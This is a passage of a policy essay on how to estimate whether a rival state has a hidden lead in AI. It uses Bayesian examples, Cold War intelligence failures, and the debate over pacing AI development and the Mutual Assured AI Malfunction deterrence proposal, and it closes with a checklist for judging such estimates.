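The assumption of no false alarms hardly affects these results. If the stronger search reported a hidden model 10% of the time when none existed, finding nothing would leave the probability at about 5% instead of 4%. The assumption matters much more when the search does find something. A report of a hidden model would be proof if there were no false alarms, but with a 10% false-alarm rate it would raise the probability from 10% to only 40%. This is because the starting odds are nine to one against a hidden model, so many of the reports would be false alarms.

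Repeating a weak search helps only if each attempt has a new chance of success. If five independent searches would each detect an existing model 20% of the time, and all five find nothing, the estimated probability that the model exists falls from 10% to about 3.5%. If all five rely on satellite images and the rival trains its model in an ordinary-looking building, they may all fail for the same reason, and the estimate should fall only to about 8%.

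A large lead is easier to find than a small one, since more people have used the model for longer. Suppose an analyst assigns a 60% probability to a lead of under two months, 30% to two to six months and 10% to more than six, and thinks collection would reveal such leads 5%, 20% and 60% of the time, respectively. If collection finds nothing, the probabilities become 67%, 28% and 5%. Finding nothing makes a very large lead less likely, but provides almost no evidence about whether the rival has the usual lead of a couple of months.

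The hardest number to estimate is the chance that collection would have worked. An analyst can estimate it from the record by counting how many of the models that later became public had already been revealed by the same sources, and how early. DeepSeek R1 is evidence against the reliability of American collection. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) cites the surprise of senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations as a sign that the intelligence agencies had not given adequate warning. One failure doesn't establish a rate, and some successes may stay secret, but anyone who puts the chance at 60% should be able to name some successes.

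### Biopreparat and the missile gap

During the Cold War, Western governments both missed a hidden programme and imagined a lead that did not exist.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty banning germ weapons, in 1972. Within two years it had created Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian pharmaceutical organisation but secretly developed such weapons and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Western agencies grew suspicious, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some respected Western scientists found this plausible.

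Western governments badly underestimated the Soviet biological weapons programme until Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described it. Satellites could photograph the buildings, but equipment for growing germs looks much the same whether the product is a vaccine or a weapon. Images of AI data centres similarly show the buildings but not what the computers inside are being used for.

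The "missile gap" was the opposite mistake. In August 1958, less than a year after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear by boasting about missile production. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles, gave some of the highest estimates, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. By September 1961 the official estimate had fallen to between 10 and 25 launchers, and even that was probably too high.

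American U-2 spy planes had found very few missiles, but they had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, so people who believed in the missile gap could reply that the missiles were somewhere else. In August 1960 the first successful Corona satellite photographed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. As coverage grew, the failure to find missiles became much stronger evidence that they weren't there. The 1958 estimate had also described what Soviet industry could build, but many people took the estimate as a forecast of what it would build.

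A country can therefore overestimate or underestimate a rival's capabilities, and the same kind of evidence doesn't always correct the error. Better photographs corrected the missile count, but it took a person from inside Biopreparat to reveal what its buildings were for. A hidden AI model is closer to Biopreparat in this respect, while a claim that a rival has vastly more chips is closer to the missile gap.

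### How sure is sure enough?

An official doesn't need to believe that a hidden model exists in order to act. The decision also depends on what each mistake would cost. Acting makes sense when the probability of a hidden model is higher than

**cost of a needless response ÷ (cost of a needless response + cost of missing a real model).**

If missing the model would do 19 times as much harm as responding needlessly, the official should act when the probability that the model exists is above 5%. In the example above, that probability is 4% if the strong search finds nothing, so the official can wait, but it is 8% if the weak search finds nothing, so the official should act.

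The probability needed to justify acting depends on the response. Requesting more satellite images costs little and makes sense at a low probability. New spending on network defence may also be reasonable at 8%, since it would be useful anyway. An attack on a foreign data centre could start a war, so it should require far stronger evidence.

### How much time a lead buys

The estimate matters most directly for proposals to slow AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asks developers to "pace" their progress by taking enough time to make models safe and letting outside evaluators confirm it. But he thinks democracies should slow down on their own by no more than American companies' lead over authoritarian states, chiefly China, because he expects projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party to pull ahead otherwise.

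Under this rule, a wrong estimate can lead to the wrong policy. If Chinese developers release their models quickly, the American lead is roughly four to nine months, after correcting the measured gap for release delays on both sides. If they hold their best models back for six months, the lead could be three months or nothing. A four-month slowdown would be safe in the first case but would lose the lead in the second, at least if Chinese progress continued at the same speed.

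Anthropic's policy contains a similar condition. Semafor reported in February 2026 that version 3.0 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped a promise to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version took effect on 24 February, the day staff at large received Mythos Preview, so a competitor that used public models to compare itself with Anthropic that week would have misjudged its position. If several companies adopted such a rule and each feared that another had a better unreleased model, none of them would pause.

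However, simple subtraction may overstate how much of its lead the US would lose by slowing down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese companies rely heavily on following American ones. They distil American models, copy methods that already work, and buy specialised training data after its price has fallen. The article estimates that without American progress to follow, China would be 13 to 14 months behind, about twice the measured gap. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would therefore have less to copy.

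The effect on the American lead depends on how the US slows down. If companies kept building models but released them later, ChinaTalk expects the true lead to hold or even grow. Limits on computing power would shrink the lead, but perhaps less than people fear, because each step in capability takes several times more compute than the last. By the earlier formula for converting a compute advantage into months, halving the American advantage would shorten the lead by about one and a half to three months.

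The argument is weaker if American companies have already stopped most of the copying. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its defences have reduced the data harvested for distillation by 90–99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. The argument would also be weaker if Chinese developers had better unreleased models that relied little on American releases.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, bases the case for pacing on hardware. He says the US has nine times China's AI computing power and considers this a more important advantage than a few months of research. Under the same formula, a ratio of nine would give a lead of roughly five to ten months. He also considers the objection that China could pool its chips in a single project while American companies could not. The relevant comparison would then be between all of China's chips and those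 of the largest American developer.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) still rejects a pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. But he proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. These limits would apply inside companies, so regulators would need to know what unreleased models were doing.

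### Is any lead large enough?

People can use the same estimate to argue for opposite policies. 80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, as saying that the US was "only six to nine months ahead of China", so every month counted. Amodei thinks a lead of that size makes some slowing possible. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that Trump opposes slowing down because he thinks the US must not lose its lead.

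In December 2026 Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, described asking people in Washington how far ahead the US would need to be. Nobody had a clear answer, including several who wanted stricter export controls and better defences against distillation so that the US could slow down more comfortably later. Qian concludes that the size of the lead people want depends more on fear than on benchmarks. If no lead is ever enough, people can always argue against regulation by saying that the US must get ahead first.

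Qian thinks much of the fear comes from advantages that do little for frontier models. China generates about twice as much electricity as the US, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and extra power can't replace missing chips. Reports of prominent researchers returning to China are also misleading. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. She says people mistake ambitions for achievements, resources for useful capabilities and a few examples for the whole picture. The 1958 missile estimate encouraged people to mistake resources for capabilities.

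Some people also profit from alarm. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, telling Trump that America had to win the "AI War". According to the article, some people who warn about China are sincere, but others want government contracts or lighter regulation.

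Qian's explanation is not a reason to dismiss the possibility of a hidden Chinese model. But anyone who worries about one should say how likely they think it is and what evidence would lower that probability. Before commissioning another estimate, an official could write down how large a lead would justify a slowdown. If no lead would justify one, a better estimate won't change the decision.

Chinese officials worry about American models too. Martin (2026) reports in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen Yixin, head of China's Ministry of State Security, named Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber in September as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. He warned of danger to China's critical infrastructure but didn't accuse anyone of using either model against China. A Chinese analyst has good reason to start with a high probability that American companies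 hold better models than they sell, since Anthropic publicly said it was withholding one.

The distrust extends to engineers. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* describes a post by DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu, who fears a future in which Anthropic alone controls the most advanced AI. He also writes that he can't stop working on AI because other companies would carry on without him. Americans give a similar reason for not slowing down. If each side assumes the worst about models it can't see, both will speed up, even if neither has a large hidden lead.

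### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that states use this mutual fear to restrain one another, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is the executive who bought the advertisement.

The paper argues that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all others, perhaps by developing weapons that defeat its rivals' nuclear forces. Rivals would therefore have a strong reason to stop it first. They could begin with spying and covert interference, move on to cyberattacks, and finally strike data centres with missiles. A state that expected this would hesitate to pursue sole control. The paper recommends that governments make this deterrence stable by explaining which projects would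 provoke sabotage, agreeing on steps of escalation, building data centres away from cities and allowing some inspection.

The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine that each superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked. In nuclear deterrence, states threaten to retaliate for an attack that everyone can see, whereas under MAIM they threaten to act before a rival finishes a project that may look like ordinary research. MAIM therefore requires states to follow each other's progress.

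A threat of sabotage deters dangerous projects only if they are more likely to be sabotaged than harmless ones. Suppose rivals would sabotage a dangerous project 60% of the time and a harmless one, by mistake, 10% of the time. A state that chose the dangerous project would raise its risk of sabotage by 50 percentage points. If poor intelligence raised the rate of mistaken sabotage to 50%, the difference would be only 10 points, and the state would have little reason not to race.

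Even the lower error rate would be worrying if dangerous projects were rare. If 10% of projects were dangerous, and monitoring detected 60% of those but also raised false alarms for 10% of harmless projects, only 40% of alarms would be correct. A government that attacked after every alarm would therefore hit a harmless project 60% of the time.

### Can states see enough for this to work?

Jason Ross Arnold's critique in AI Frontiers is mainly that states would rely too much on chips, data centres and computing power, and miss new algorithms and training methods. For example, China might buy many chips for a national cloud service, and American officials might mistake this for a race to superintelligence. Or they might see nothing unusual while a Chinese company developed a much better design. Development is also spread across many companies and sites, which gives intelligence agencies more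 to watch.

If a rival's breakthrough took only days, a state might not confirm it in time to respond. Officials who knew this could decide to attack on weak evidence, and the rival, expecting the attack, would have a reason to strike first. Spying could add to the danger, because an agent who can observe a rival's progress can probably steal its methods too. A state that feared sabotage might also spread false information to make its models look less capable than they were.

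Other critics reach similar conclusions. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* argues that the proposal lacks clear limits that outsiders can monitor, and questions whether sabotage could stop progress. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* doubts the common assumption that great powers will recognise the critical threshold before a rival reaches superintelligence.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not governments adopted MAIM. Intelligence agencies already spy on foreign AI projects and prepare attacks on computer networks. In their view, a shared understanding about sabotage would make mistakes less likely than a race in which each side had to guess how the other would react. (Adam Khoja, who was not an author of the original paper, works for Hendrycks's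 organisation, which also funds AI Frontiers.)

Hendrycks and Khoja also offer a clearer limit, an "intelligence recursion", in which AI research runs without human involvement. The critic David Abecassis argues that this could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months to years. If intelligence agencies had an independent 20% chance of noticing the recursion each month, they would have about a 74% chance of finding it in time if it took six months, but only a 20% chance if it took one. Whether the threat is credible therefore depends largely on how fast the recursion would be.

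Hendrycks and Khoja defend vague limits by pointing out that the US has never specified exactly which cyberattack would provoke a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. This is a good argument against demanding perfectly precise rules. It is less convincing on the problem of observation, because everyone would notice if the grid failed, while a company could hand its research over to AI systems without any visible change outside the building.

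Supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) expect fear of sabotage to lead states to accept inspections, which would reduce the uncertainty. That could happen, but the technology for checking a rival's data centre is still immature. Until it improves, MAIM would depend mainly on espionage, and one side might learn more than the other. Arnold thinks spying is easier for China because American companies have lax security, while Chinese companies operate under a state with strong surveillance powers. The US may therefore be more likely both to miss a real threat and to react to a false one.

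Hendrycks and Khoja are right that governments won't stop considering sabotage just because critics object to a doctrine. But their reply doesn't show that states could identify the right target. Until states can, early steps such as a private warning or a demand for an explanation are much easier to justify than an attack, because a government can withdraw them if it turns out to be wrong.

### A checklist for someone else's estimate

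1. **What is the rival supposed to be ahead in?** Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?* points out that American products can do some tasks that Chinese ones can't, while Chinese open models allow uses that American ones don't. A lead should name its tasks.
2. **Which models and dates does it compare?** Ask whether the figure covers public or internal models, and when the clock starts.
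3. **What was the starting probability?** If the analyst gives none, ask how often similar claims have been true.
4. **How likely is the evidence if the claim is false?** A new data centre or a pause in releases may have an ordinary explanation.
5. **How many separate origins does the evidence have?** Trace each report back to the person, document or image behind it.
6. **What could the search have missed?** If the estimate relies on silence, ask which past models the same sources found, and how early.
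7. **Does the hardware fit?** The claimed model should be within reach of the rival's chips.
8. **Who benefits if people believe it?** Look for budgets, contracts, regulations or sales that depend on the answer.
9. **What would change the estimate, and what would change the decision?** An analyst should be able to name a finding that would move the number, and an official should know how far it would have to move.
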